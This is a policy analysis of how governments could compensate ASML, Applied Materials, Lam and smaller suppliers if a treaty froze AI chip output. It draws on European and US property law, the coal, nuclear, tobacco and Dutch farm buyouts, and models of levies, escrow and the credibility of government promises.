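The main protection for property in Europe is Article 1 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. A state that takes property normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If the state only controls how property is used, it has to strike a fair balance between the owners' interests and the public's, and it may not have to pay anything. ASML would still own its factories and patents under an output cap, so a court would probably treat the cap as control of use.

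Lost future sales are an even weaker basis for a claim. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the government paid dealers for their stock but not for their lost business. A distributor, Ian Edgar (Liverpool), complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court rejected the complaint in 2000, partly because future income counts as a possession only once a company has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it.

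Dutch law also gives a right to compensation for some lawful government acts. According to a legal paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, the two main tests are whether the damage goes beyond "normal societal risk" and whether it is an abnormal burden. ASML could argue that a treaty aimed at a handful of companies is not a normal risk of doing business. The state could reply that ASML has needed export licences for years and knew governments might tighten them.

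The coal ban shows how Dutch courts weigh such arguments. The German energy companies RWE and Uniper had opened modern coal plants in 2015 and 2016. A law of December 2019 banned power stations from burning coal, from 2025 for RWE's older Amer plant and from 2030 for the modern plants. RWE sued for €1.4 billion and Uniper for €1 billion, according to DutchNews.nl's *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022), though BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Uniper never disclosed its figure. The companies said the government had invited them to build the plants. The government said the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted compensation for bad investments.

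On 30 November 2022 the district court in The Hague rejected all the claims, which rested on the Convention and on the property article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (Levashova 2023, *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court*). The court agreed that the ban interfered with the companies' property but found it proportionate. According to IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*, it also held that the owners could have foreseen that a ban would follow if emissions did not fall very sharply before 2020. The court's commercial chamber decided the case, which makes it hard to dismiss the ruling as environmental activism (GAVC Law 2022, *Dutch court denies RWE Uniper damages for coal phase out*). In June 2025 the appeal court confirmed that the state owed Uniper nothing and ruled the same way on RWE's appeal (Gerechtshof Den Haag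 2025).

The time companies had to adjust also mattered. The court upheld the law with its transition periods of about five and ten years, according to answers to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen. A third company, Vattenfall, had to close its Hemweg plant almost immediately, and the government paid it €52.5 million. A cap that took effect a few months after governments signed it would therefore give ASML a better claim than one announced years ahead.

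ASML could fairly say that nobody foresaw a cap on chip output when it built its present factories, but that would be harder to say about an expansion it approved after treaty talks had begun. Governments could limit how much they owe by announcing early that they won't compensate companies for later investment, though the announcement would alarm ASML's suppliers and their banks.

Germany's nuclear exit had a different outcome because the state had made specific promises. A 2002 law fixed how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In late 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives, and after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it reversed the extension and set closing dates. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the exit was mostly lawful and was not an expropriation. But the court required a remedy for electricity that the 2002 law had allowed RWE and Vattenfall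 to produce and that they no longer could, and for money that companies had invested during the few months when they could rely on the extension.

The government's first compensation law was inadequate, and the court said so in 2020. In 2021 the government settled for about €2.4 billion.

| Company | Payment in the 2021 settlement |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425m |
| RWE | €880m |
| EnBW | €80m |
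| E.ON's nuclear business | €42.5m |

Most of an equipment maker's losses would be more like those in the Dutch case than the German one, since no government has promised ASML a certain number of EUV sales. The German precedent would help companies that had relied on a specific commitment, such as a licence to ship a nearly finished machine. Rapidus might have a similar claim, because Japan paid it to build an advanced fab, but much depends on what the subsidy agreements promise.

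### American law, investment treaties and export licences

The Fifth Amendment bars the US government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Applied or Lam would have a strong claim if the government seized machines from their factories. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978) to a rule that only limits what an owner can do. Companies seldom win under this test, which weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

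If a treaty limited TSMC's output and TSMC then cancelled its orders from an equipment maker such as Applied Materials, the equipment maker would have a problem similar to the Omnia Commercial Company's in the First World War. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The US government requisitioned the steel company's entire output, so Omnia lost the contract and a large profit. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, and owed Omnia nothing.

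Permit holders have little protection either. In *Mitchell Arms* (1993), the government had withdrawn a company's permits to import rifles. A federal appeals court rejected the company's claim because its business had always depended on those permits. Companies have a stronger claim when the government has signed a contract with them. In *Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a change in the law broke its promises to savings banks. The American subsidy contracts for new fabs might support a similar claim, but chipmakers hold most of those contracts.

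Investment treaties let foreign investors sue a state before private arbitrators. RWE and Uniper also tried this, under the Energy Charter Treaty. SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023) reports that a German court found RWE's case inadmissible under EU law, and that Uniper withdrew its case at the request of the German government, which had rescued Uniper's parent company. The proceedings still cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million. A minister confirmed in a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen that all the international cases had ended.

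Equipment makers would probably do no better, because these treaties protect investments in a foreign country, but the companies mostly build at home and export. ASML can't use a treaty to sue the Netherlands, its home country, and the United States and the Netherlands have no modern investment treaty with each other. Exporting a machine to South Korea usually doesn't count as investing there. Governments that agreed on a cap could also exclude such claims in the text of their agreement.

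Experience with export controls supports the same conclusion. There is no known payment to ASML, Applied, Lam, KLA or Tokyo Electron for a refused or withdrawn export licence. When the Dutch government partly revoked an ASML licence at the start of 2024, ASML told investors that it expected no material effect, so it had little to claim for. A search might find confidential settlements, but the companies would probably have mentioned a large one in their accounts.

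Governments have sometimes compensated exporters without a court order. In January 1980, President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union. Farmers would be voting in that year's election, and the US government took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support prices.

Equipment makers would have to rely on that kind of political pressure, and the compensation they could get would depend on how likely they were to win. If ASML thought it had a 30 percent chance of stopping a freeze that would cost it €53 billion, fighting would be worth about €16 billion to it, before campaign costs. It should prefer any secure offer above that. If its directors measured the loss by the €470 billion fall in share value instead, fighting would seem worth about €140 billion, which no Dutch cabinet would pay. A political settlement therefore depends partly on getting ASML to negotiate over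 present profit rather than share value.

### What economists found about carbon permits

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, with encouraging results. *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* (Bovenberg and Goulder, 2001) estimates the cost of protecting coal and oil companies from a carbon tax. It uses a model of the whole US economy, with 13 industries and yearly results from 2000 to 2075. Companies in the model look ahead when they invest, and they can't move machines from one industry to another without cost. The model therefore shows how much a coal company's shares fall on the day the government announces the tax.

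In one model, a tax of $25 per ton of carbon raises the price of coal by about 54 percent within two years and eventually cuts coal output by almost a quarter. If the government uses the revenue to lower income taxes, coal companies lose 28 percent of their share value and oil and gas companies lose 5 percent. The tax has the same effect in the model as capping emissions and auctioning the permits. Under such a cap, the government could prevent the whole loss by giving the coal industry only 4.3 percent of its permits free and the oil and gas industry 15 percent.

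The shares are small because companies pass most of the cost on to their customers. Suppose a mine sells coal for $20 a ton and must buy an $11 permit for each ton. If it can raise its price by $10.50, it loses only 50 cents on each ton it still sells. Giving the mine about one in 22 of its permits for free would cover that loss, and slightly more would also cover the tons it no longer sells. In the model, coal companies lose $4.9 billion of share value, while the permits they need are worth $119.5 billion.

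Giving away all the permits would make coal companies worth about 11 times as much as before the policy. It would also raise the cost to the economy, because the government would have less revenue with which to cut other taxes. Removing a ton of carbon dioxide would cost about $95, compared with $64 if companies got just enough permits to protect their share value and $60 if they got none.

Bovenberg and Goulder also tested a rule that industry might prefer, in which the government keeps each industry's total tax payments unchanged. With cash rebates, that rule would multiply the value of coal companies by more than 40, because the government would repay them for costs that their customers bear. ASML could similarly ask for its lost sales of €10.3 billion a year instead of its lost profit of €5.8 billion, even though it would not have to buy parts for the machines it didn't build.

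Later studies support the finding that a small share is enough. *The Effect on Asset Values* (Burtraw, Palmer and colleagues, 2002) found that 7.5 percent of auction revenue would preserve the value of existing American power plants. *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program* (Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky, 2010) again used a model of the whole US economy that accounts for how slowly capital moves. It found that giving away less than 15 percent of all allowances would generally prevent profit losses in the industries that a national emissions limit would hurt most. These results come from models, most of them built by researchers with ties to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

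The finding applies only partly to chip equipment makers. A coal company still sells most of its coal, at a higher price, so it holds permits and can pass on their cost. An equipment maker would hold no chip quotas and couldn't pass on the cost of lost orders. It resembles the oil refineries and electric utilities in Bovenberg and Goulder's model, which lose about 5 percent of their share value and gain nothing when coal companies receive free permits. Bovenberg and Goulder suggest in a footnote that the government could give such companies permits to sell to fuel suppliers. Similarly, ASML could in principle receive chip quotas and sell them to TSMC.

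Compensation also costs more when capital is hard to move. When Bovenberg and Goulder raised the cost of adding or removing machines in their model, the coal industry's share rose from 4.3 to 6.7 percent. ASML could put its halls and lithography engineers to very few other uses, so its share should be higher still.

### Whether chip rents would cover the losses

In the middle case, the five large equipment makers would lose about $33 billion of sales a year, or about $17 billion of pre-tax profit at a 50 percent margin. If Besi, Zeiss and the many smaller companies together lose half that much, the total upstream loss is about $25 billion a year. The low and high estimates for each firm give a range of $13 billion to $39 billion.

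The extra profit on chips depends on how much a freeze would raise their price. Suppose AI chip sales are $400 billion a year, a round assumption for late 2026, and demand would have grown by 30 percent. With output frozen, the price has to rise until buyers want only the chips that exist. Economists measure buyers' response by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The price rises by this factor:

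new price ÷ old price = (demand at the old price ÷ supply) raised to the power (1 ÷ elasticity)

| Elasticity | Price rise in the first year | Yearly scarcity rent | Share needed to cover $25bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak response) | 69% | $276bn | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | $120bn | 21% |
| 2 (strong response) | 14% | $56bn | 45% |

Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for AI chips. AI companies have paid very high prices during the shortage, which suggests that demand responds weakly to price, but some of them depend on investors who could lose patience. The rent covers the upstream loss in every row, and a price rise of just over 6 percent would be enough to cover it. But the share of the rent needed is higher than coal's 4.3 percent in every row and higher than oil and gas's 15 percent in two.

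The rent would grow if demand kept growing. After three years of 30 percent growth in demand, the rent would be about $190 billion even with an elasticity of 2, while the loss measured against 2026 would still be $25 billion. Equipment makers' backlogs would delay the first payments, so a fund could build up before it had to pay out much. If AI demand collapsed, the rent would disappear, but so would most of the loss, and a government could reasonably stop paying compensation.

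Nvidia, TSMC and the memory companies would also have a claim on the money, because without the freeze they would have sold 30 percent more chips. At a 50 percent profit margin, they would have earned $60 billion on the extra sales in the first year. With an elasticity of 1, the $120 billion of rent would cover that lost profit and leave $60 billion, more than enough to compensate the equipment makers. With an elasticity of 2, the rent would be only $56 billion, so the chip companies would be slightly worse off even if they kept all of it, and they would resist sharing any.

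Chip companies would also say that they were already earning much of the rent, because prices were high before any treaty. A freeze would keep prices high by stopping the new fabs that would have lowered them. The companies would therefore earn more than they would have without a treaty, but compared with the previous year, they would see a new tax and no extra profit.

The level of the cap affects the losses and the rent differently. A freeze does most of its damage to equipment makers at once, while scarcity may take a few years to raise prices much. Bovenberg, Goulder and Gurney found something similar for pollution in *Efficiency Costs of Meeting Industry-Distributional Constraints Under Environmental Permits and Taxes* (2003). When the required cut is small, the cost of protecting profits is much larger than the policy's other costs, but its relative importance falls as the cut grows.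 A moratorium on AI chips would be the exception, because it would leave no new chips to earn rent, so compensation would have to come from taxes or perhaps from a charge on cloud companies' existing chips.

### Auctions, levies and taxes

Governments could auction the quotas. This should collect most of the rent without anyone having to estimate it, because companies would bid roughly what a quota was worth to them. But TSMC makes nearly all AI processors, and an auction with one serious bidder raises little money. Governments could avoid this by auctioning the quotas to chip designers or cloud companies, which would then hire TSMC to make the chips. To keep chips away from competitors, the largest cloud companies might buy far more quotas than they needed, so the auction would have to limit how much each company could buy.

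A levy on each chip would be simpler. If manufacturers made 10 million accelerators a year, a levy of $2,500 each would raise $25 billion. Under a binding ceiling, sellers would pay most of this levy. They would already be charging the price at which buyers want exactly 10 million chips. Raising it by $2,500 would leave some unsold, so Nvidia and its manufacturers would have to accept less profit. But if the levy were larger than the rent, some chips would no longer be worth making and output would fall below the ceiling. The US tobacco buyout of 2004 raised its money similarly, from cigarette makers.

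General taxation would still work if the ceiling were very low or chip prices fell. There is also a moral argument for it, since everyone would benefit if a ceiling prevented a catastrophe. The $25 billion is about 0.02 percent of world output, but the burden would be much heavier for some countries if each had to compensate its own companies. Replacing ASML's lost operating profit would take a little over 1 percent of Dutch public spending, in years when ASML was also paying nearly €1 billion less in tax. Much of the money would go to foreign shareholders, and opposition parties would certainly point that out.

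A levy seems the best main source of compensation if output is frozen at or near its present level. Governments could start it at a low rate and raise it as chip prices rose, with tax money as a reserve. An auction might raise more, but it would take longer to set up, and Nvidia and TSMC would fight it harder because it would be designed to take the whole rent.

### Which countries would gain and which would have to be paid

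| Country | Who could earn scarcity rent | Sales lost by its large equipment makers | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron | $17bn | Could pay its own companies from the rent |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Little | Gains, and could contribute |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Little | Gains, and could contribute |
| Netherlands | None | $12bn | Needs payment from abroad |
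| Japan | Very little, unless Rapidus gets a quota | $5bn | Needs some payment from abroad |
| Germany | None | None, but Zeiss and Trumpf lose sales | Needs some payment from abroad |

About half the upstream loss would fall on American companies, so the US government could move money from Nvidia to Applied and Lam without involving another government. Compensating for the rest, about $12 billion a year including smaller suppliers, would require sending money abroad. The amount is only 3 percent of AI chip sales, but members of Congress would have to explain why American money was going to a Dutch company while Applied was laying people off in Texas.

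Where governments collected the levy would affect who had to agree to share it. Taiwan could collect it when chips left TSMC's plants, South Korea when memory left SK Hynix's, and the United States when Nvidia sold the finished product. American cloud companies would pay much of the higher price in any case, so part of the rent would move from one group of American shareholders to another. European and Japanese buyers would also pay higher prices, but their governments would get nothing back unless the treaty gave them a share.

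China would probably compensate its own companies. Its chip designers and fabs would earn rent on whatever quota it received, and its toolmakers would lose AI orders, so Beijing could tax the designers and fabs to pay the toolmakers, as Washington could with American companies. It would have little reason to help compensate ASML, except perhaps to win Dutch support for easier access to machines for making older chips.

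Even if governments did nothing, ASML could collect some of the rent by raising its service prices. It would have to charge about 50 percent more for service and upgrades to replace all of its lost operating profit. AI fabs could afford that, but fabs that make phone and car chips would earn no AI rent and would object strongly to paying the same prices.

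## Choosing a form of compensation and testing whether it would hold

Yearly payments from a fund that governments had financed in advance would probably weaken equipment makers' opposition more than any other form of compensation. A one-off payment might persuade a company to accept a cap, but once paid, the company would gain by getting the cap lifted. Neither kind of payment would fully replace the engineering teams and national influence that could be lost during a long freeze.

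### Six ways to pay

Krueger proposed government buyouts of companies in the AI chip supply chain. An asterisk marks forms of compensation that are not in any known proposal for limiting AI chips. The costs are for a freeze in the middle case.

| Form | Who would like it | Rough cost | How companies could game it | Effect on restarting production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off buyout | Shareholders, lenders | €53bn for ASML's lost profit, or €590bn for all its shares | Inflate orders before the valuation date | Small, unless governments dismantle the plants |
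| Yearly payments for lost profit* | Shareholders, managers | $25bn a year for the whole supply chain | Report lower profits | Depends on what the company keeps |
| Guaranteed purchases of machines* | Managers, parts makers, unions | €10bn a year for ASML | Place orders that nobody intends to honour | Makes restarting very fast |
| Wage and retraining support* | Workers, local governments | €1bn for 7,000 ASML jobs | Claim for staff they would have kept anyway | Wages keep teams together, retraining disperses them |
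| Research contracts* | Engineers, managers | €2bn a year for a third of ASML's research and administration | Charge ordinary product research to the contract | Keeps skills alive |
| More sales of older tools to China* | Large toolmakers, China | Little public money, but a security risk | Sell advanced tools under an older label | Preserves DUV production better than EUV |

A later government would find it hard to take back a one-off payment, so shareholders would like it. But if ASML received €53 billion and governments then lifted the ceiling, ASML would keep the money and regain €5.8 billion of operating profit a year, so it would have as much reason to lobby against the ceiling as before. Governments could demand repayment if the ceiling ended early, though by then ASML might have spent the money on share buybacks.

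Yearly payments that end with the ceiling avoid this problem, because the company would lose its payments if the ceiling were lifted. If governments covered ASML's entire profit shortfall, ASML would gain nothing by finding other customers. It would do better under a fixed payment based on its profit in the year before treaty talks began, because it could keep whatever else it earned. Governments could tie the payment to AI chip sales in case the AI boom ended on its own.

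Guaranteed purchases would keep assembly halls and parts makers busy, which cash for ASML might not do. But they would be wasteful, because governments would pay €10.3 billion for machines to replace €5.8 billion of profit, and the difference would be spent building machines nobody could use. Stored EUV machines would also help any country that seized them leave the treaty and quickly expand chip production. Buying a year's supply of spare parts from small suppliers would be much safer and cheaper.

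During the 2009 slump, the Dutch government paid to keep engineering teams together. It helped pay workers whose hours had been cut and funded temporary posts for industrial researchers at universities and institutes. This worked for a slump that ended within two years, but under a permanent cap the same support would mostly postpone the job losses.

Research contracts could pay for equipment to check compliance with the cap, such as sealed counters on lithography machines or instruments that compare a finished package with its declared design. ASML and KLA would be good at this because their machines already record what they process. But if 50 fabs each needed $20 million of equipment, sales would total only $1 billion, less than a tenth of what ASML would lose in one year. To make up the loss, the contracts would have to fund other research too, and work on better lithography could violate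 a treaty that restricted chip research. An independent party should also test the counters, because ASML would be monitoring its own customers.

Letting equipment makers sell more to China would cost taxpayers least, but it couldn't replace much of the loss. ASML is on course to sell about €8.5 billion of goods and services to China in 2026. It would have to more than double those sales to make up for a freeze, while Congress is trying to reduce them. Inspectors would also have to cover every Chinese fab that received DUV machines, because fabs can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times.

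A sensible package would probably combine yearly payments for the large companies, early cash for small suppliers, and wage support or research contracts for the teams that would be hardest to rebuild.

### The tobacco buyout

Beginning in the 1930s, the US government limited how much tobacco farmers could sell. The right to sell tobacco, called quota, became property that families inherited and leased out. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program To End*, from the USDA Economic Research Service, describes growers as being in a downward spiral by the early 2000s, in which higher prices reduced demand and lower demand led to smaller quotas.

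Congress abolished tobacco quotas in October 2004. It paid quota owners $7 for each pound of quota they held in 2002, and growers $3 for each pound they could market that year. About 437,000 owners and 57,000 growers qualified, and most of the growers also owned quota. Cigarette manufacturers and importers financed the buyout through a levy. Virginia Cooperative Extension (2005) puts the total at $10.14 billion, including $500 million for disposing of unsold tobacco.

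The government paid in yearly instalments from 2005 to 2014 and offered no lump sum, according to the Social Security Administration's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program (TTPP) or The Tobacco Buyout* (2023). At an interest rate of 5 percent, ten equal yearly payments are worth about 77 percent of their face value. Recipients who wanted cash immediately could sell their remaining payments to a bank.

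Growers put up little opposition because many had wanted a buyout for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*, a presidential commission and Philip Morris, the leading cigarette maker, had both endorsed the idea, and several earlier bills had failed. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center describes farmers placing their hopes in one failed buyout after another until Congress attached this one to a corporate tax bill. There seems to have been no serious campaign to restore the quotas afterward, although PolicyRisk notes that production moved to fewer and larger farms.

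Equipment makers would be harder to satisfy than tobacco growers were, because a company like ASML would be taking money to accept a limit. The tobacco buyout removed a limit on production. From 2005 anyone could grow and sell as much tobacco as they liked (Congressional Research Service, 2005), so growers could take the money and go on farming.

The buyout may be more useful as a warning about how a chip ceiling could end. If governments gave TSMC permanent quotas, TSMC would own a valuable asset and might demand payment before anyone abolished the quotas. It would have a weaker claim to payment if the quotas expired every year.

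Companies can also stop paying quickly, as tobacco growers learned. Cigarette makers had promised them yearly payments in 1999. When the buyout passed, the companies sued for a refund of what they had paid in 2004, although the first buyout money wasn't due until 2005. They won at first, but North Carolina's supreme court later sided with the growers. The buyout payments were more reliable because the levy that funded them didn't need a new vote in Congress each year, and they continued under two presidents.

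### Germany's payments to lignite companies

Germany's deal with its lignite companies is a closer match for negotiations with ASML, because there were only two large recipients. RWE and LEAG owned about 90 percent of the country's generating capacity from lignite, a soft brown coal. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) explains that this concentration made a competitive auction difficult. Germany held auctions for its more numerous hard coal plants, in which owners bid for payments to close early. Plants that stayed open would face closure without compensation from 2027. Governments could use a similar auction for small parts makers, but ASML would have no one to bid against.

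Germany promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG in a contract that parliament approved in January 2021, and the companies gave up their right to sue. According to *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (2020), the government chose a contract to avoid claims like the one Uniper was threatening to bring against the Netherlands. Westphal, an expert witness to the German parliament, argued that a contract would protect the companies against later changes much better than a law would. A contract with ASML would give the company the same protection, which would also make it harder to change the terms later in taxpayers' favor.

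The calculation was less impressive. Greenpeace (2021) complained that the total stayed at €4.35 billion throughout the legislative process while politicians rewrote its legal basis, which suggests that they settled on a figure first and justified it afterwards. The European Commission also doubted Germany's original assumption that some plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. It eventually accepted the payment to RWE because the company's lost profits were larger than the compensation, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023).

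RWE had to wait for the European Commission's approval because EU rules restrict government payments to companies. By December 2023, it had closed five power plant units and a briquette factory without receiving any of the compensation (RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023)). LEAG waited until 2025. A Dutch payment to ASML would probably need the same approval. ASML could survive a three-year wait, but many of its suppliers couldn't.

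LEAG's payments come in two parts, a structure that would suit equipment makers well. About €1.2 billion covers fixed costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers, regardless of when the plants close (European Newsroom). The rest depends on lost profits, and Bayern Innovativ's *EU releases funds for coal phase-out* reports that LEAG can receive it until 2042, but only if the federal energy regulator confirms the losses. A chip package could likewise guarantee money for staff and idle plant, but pay for lost profits only while AI demand remained high.

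The deal seems to have changed what the companies argue about. Before it, they could threaten to sue. In October 2022, during the energy crisis, RWE agreed to close its newest plants in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra compensation. In return, it could run two older units for another 15 months while electricity prices were high. By 2026, RWE's chief executive wanted to keep plants beyond 2030 only as a reserve, and only if the government paid for them (Energy Market Price (2026)). The government has postponed until 2027 the review that will help settle that question (Clean Energy Wire, *Government pushes German coal exit stocktake to 2027*).

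Payment wasn't the only reason for the change. Coal was already declining, and by September 2026 enough plants had closed to pass the legal target for 2029 (Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phaseout* (2026)). Germany had also promised about €40 billion to the coal regions, roughly nine times what it promised the companies. If the same ratio applied around Eindhoven, aid to the region would cost far more than a second Project Beethoven.

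### The Dutch livestock buyouts

The Dutch government has been paying livestock farmers to close their farms to reduce nitrogen pollution, which damages nature reserves. Farmers protested throughout the summer of 2022, even though the government had set aside €7 billion for buyouts. That October the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency called the targets for voluntary buyouts unrealistic, which made compulsory ones more likely, according to Dutch News' *Voluntary farm buyouts ‘unlikely to be enough to meet nitrogen targets’* (2022). A new farmers' party won the provincial elections the following March.

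Many farmers still applied once the buyout schemes opened. In 2024 the Dutch government added nearly €1.45 billion to the two main schemes after receiving more than 1,300 applications (3tres3's *The Netherlands* (2024)). By December, about 1,700 farmers had signed up (Dutch News' *Some 1,700 livestock farmers signed up for buyout schemes* (2024)).

Fewer farmers went through with it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Livestock housing emissions decreased by 18%, half due to farm closure schemes* (2026) counted 1,329 participants in five schemes since 2019. The government left 38 percent of the €4.2 billion it had offered unspent, so participants received an average of about €2 million each. Ammonia emissions from livestock housing fell by 18 percent, and the schemes accounted for about half of that drop. But only 2 percent of cattle farmers took part, compared with 8 percent of pig farmers.

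The schemes also attracted the wrong farms. The government spent €1.81 billion buying out 723 farms. A journalistic investigation reported in NL Times' *Farm buyout scheme could have been €1.5 billion cheaper* found that buying out a few hundred of the largest polluters would have cut three times as much nitrogen for much less money. A voluntary scheme for chip suppliers would have a similar problem, because companies already struggling would apply first.

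The best evidence on why farmers refused comes from *Doeltreffendheid en doelmatigheid van geselecteerde stikstofbronmaatregelen* (van der Werf, Splinter and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 13 advisers who had worked with more than 300 farmers. Many farmers were put off because taking part meant they could never again keep the same kind of animal, on that site or anywhere else. Prices for milk, eggs and meat also rose after the schemes opened, so some farmers did better by carrying on or selling to a neighbour. Others refused because they distrusted the government.

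Some farmers used the schemes to delay their decision. They signed, received a fifth of the money in advance, and set it aside in case they changed their minds. Others may have postponed retirement to qualify. Equipment makers could similarly keep an unprofitable factory open until governments had counted it.

ASML in 2026 is like a farmer whose prices have just risen. An offer based on its profits two years earlier would look poor, and a permanent ban on resuming production would make it look worse. A newer Dutch scheme without such a ban offers €627 million to dairy farmers who shrink their herds by 10 to 20 percent and keep farming (Boerenbusiness' *Over 600 million in subsidies for downsizing dairy farms* (2026)). This is much closer to what a chip freeze would require of ASML.

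### When nobody knows who will lose

A policy that would benefit most people can fail because they don't know beforehand who will benefit. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* how this can happen when everyone votes in their own interest. Suppose 100 small suppliers vote on a ceiling. Forty know they will gain €1 million each, perhaps because they can sell inspection equipment. Of the other 60, 20 will gain €1 million each and 40 will lose €1 million each, but none knows which group it will be in. Each of the 60 therefore faces an average loss of about €330,000 and votes against the ceiling, which fails by 60 votes to 40. If governments imposed it anyway, 60 suppliers would gain and could vote to keep it.

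Compensation can solve this problem. If the 60 winners paid €40 million to the 40 losers, every loser would break even and every winner would still be about €330,000 better off. All 100 could then vote for the ceiling, provided they believed the payments would come.

The argument barely applies to ASML, Applied or Lam, which already know they would lose. It applies better to small suppliers, and to TSMC and the memory companies, whose gain or loss would depend on quotas that governments hadn't yet allocated. Governments might therefore win over chipmakers more cheaply by publishing the quota rules before asking for support than by paying them.

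A comment on the paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues more hopefully that once a reform is in place, people have a reason to move into activities that benefit from it, and will then vote to keep it. A toolmaker that built a business in inspection equipment would come to support inspections, though that market would be too small to win over a company as large as ASML.

### Why companies might not believe a promise

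Avinash Dixit and John Londregan's *Redistributive Politics and Economic Efficiency* (1995) explains why governments often prop up declining industries instead of helping people leave them. Politicians give money to groups whose votes they want. A worker who moves to a better job may leave such a group and so can't rely on a promise of future help, which may make it safer to stay in the declining industry.

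ASML would face a similar choice. If it moved its engineers to other work and closed its empty halls, it would have fewer threatened jobs to pressure a future Dutch cabinet with, so it might keep the halls open just to protect its claim to compensation. Governments could avoid this by paying ASML the same amount whether or not it stayed in the business.

Acemoglu and Robinson distinguished losing income from losing political power in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. A group that expects to lose power has more reason to block a change now, because it won't be able to demand compensation later the way a group that loses only income can. In their later model, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), elites tend to block development when political competition is limited and their power is threatened. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its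 background paper for Acemoglu and Robinson's Nobel Prize, describes the underlying difficulty that rulers can't make a believable promise if everyone can see they will later have a reason to break it.

This argument applies more to some equipment makers than to others. ASML would keep considerable power under a freeze, because AI fabs couldn't run for long without its engineers and parts. A small company that made parts only for new machines would lose both its sales and its influence. Krueger's plan would take away ASML's power too, since there would be no AI fabs left to service.

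The effect of distrust on the value of a promise is easy to estimate. If there is a constant risk each year that governments stop paying for good:

value of the promise = yearly payment × (1 − risk) ÷ (discount rate + risk)

A promise to replace ASML's after-tax loss of €4.8 billion a year would be worth €53 billion at a 9 percent discount rate if ASML fully trusted it. The table shows how the value falls if ASML expects governments to break the promise, and how much an escrow account would help. A neutral bank would hold several years of payments in the account, and governments would top it up each year. If they stopped, ASML would still receive payments from the account.

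| Yearly risk that governments stop paying | No escrow | Two years in escrow | Five years in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €53bn | €53bn | €53bn |
| 10% | €23bn | €28bn | €33bn |
| 20% | €13bn | €20bn | €27bn |

Fighting the cap would be worth about €16 billion to ASML if it had a 30 percent chance of winning. It should therefore accept an unsecured promise of compensation if it thinks the yearly risk of the promise being broken is 10 percent, and refuse if it thinks the risk is 20 percent. With two years of payments in escrow, it should accept at either level of risk. Since an offer can easily fail for lack of trust, adding security may be cheaper than raising the amount.

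### Escrow, guarantees and a right to resume sales

Governments could fill a two-year escrow account without borrowing. If equipment makers had a two-year backlog and customers honoured it, a chip levy of $25 billion a year would raise $50 billion before the companies lost much income. That would cover two years of losses for the whole supply chain. A five-year account would need $125 billion, so governments would have to borrow or charge a much higher levy.

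Small suppliers need advance payment more than escrow. Governments could follow the Dutch farm schemes by paying a fifth of the compensation when a company signs and more when it meets agreed conditions. Some companies would take the advance and fail anyway, but the sums would be small.

A treaty could fix the Dutch and Japanese shares of the levy and reduce the chip quota of any country that withheld them. The United States could still leave the treaty, but then the ceiling would probably collapse too, and ASML's customers would start ordering again. The greater danger for ASML is a government that keeps the ceiling but stops paying, which the quota penalty addresses.

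A right to resume sales if governments missed a payment would let ASML start shipping again under an agreement that restricts equipment sales, as MIRI's draft treaty does. It would not help under a ceiling on chip output alone, because ASML would never have lost the right to sell and its customers would still have no use for the machines. Such a right would also let one missed budget vote weaken the whole agreement.

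A right to suspend service at AI fabs whose owners hadn't paid the levy would protect ASML better. Chipmakers would have a strong reason to pay on time, and a dispute would reduce AI chip output instead of increasing it. ASML could misuse this right to demand higher service prices, so an arbitrator should have to confirm each missed payment before ASML suspends service.

Governments would want assurances too. As in Germany, they could ask companies to give up lawsuits in return for payment. They couldn't realistically forbid Applied or Lam to lobby, and a ban in the United States would probably violate the First Amendment. To discourage lobbying against the cap, they would have to rely on payments that end when the cap does.

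### Losses that money replaces badly

ASML could afford to keep 7,000 of its engineers for a while, at about €1 billion a year. But good engineers don't want to spend years on machines that nobody will buy, and the best ones would find other jobs first. EUV lithography took more than two decades to get from early research to mass production, and much of what the engineers learned isn't written down, so a later payment couldn't quickly rebuild a team that had broken up.

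ASML's technological lead would depend more on the treaty's terms than on the size of the payment. If China accepted a limit on chip output but could still develop its own lithography machines, Chinese toolmakers might catch up while ASML had little new to sell. A worldwide research ban would protect the lead in principle, though ASML's skills would still fade. The Dutch would therefore care a lot about whether inspectors could check Chinese research, which is much harder than counting wafers.

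National leverage is also hard to price. Jetten values ASML partly because both the United States and China depend on it. A payment to shareholders would not preserve that leverage, but a vote on equipment sales might.

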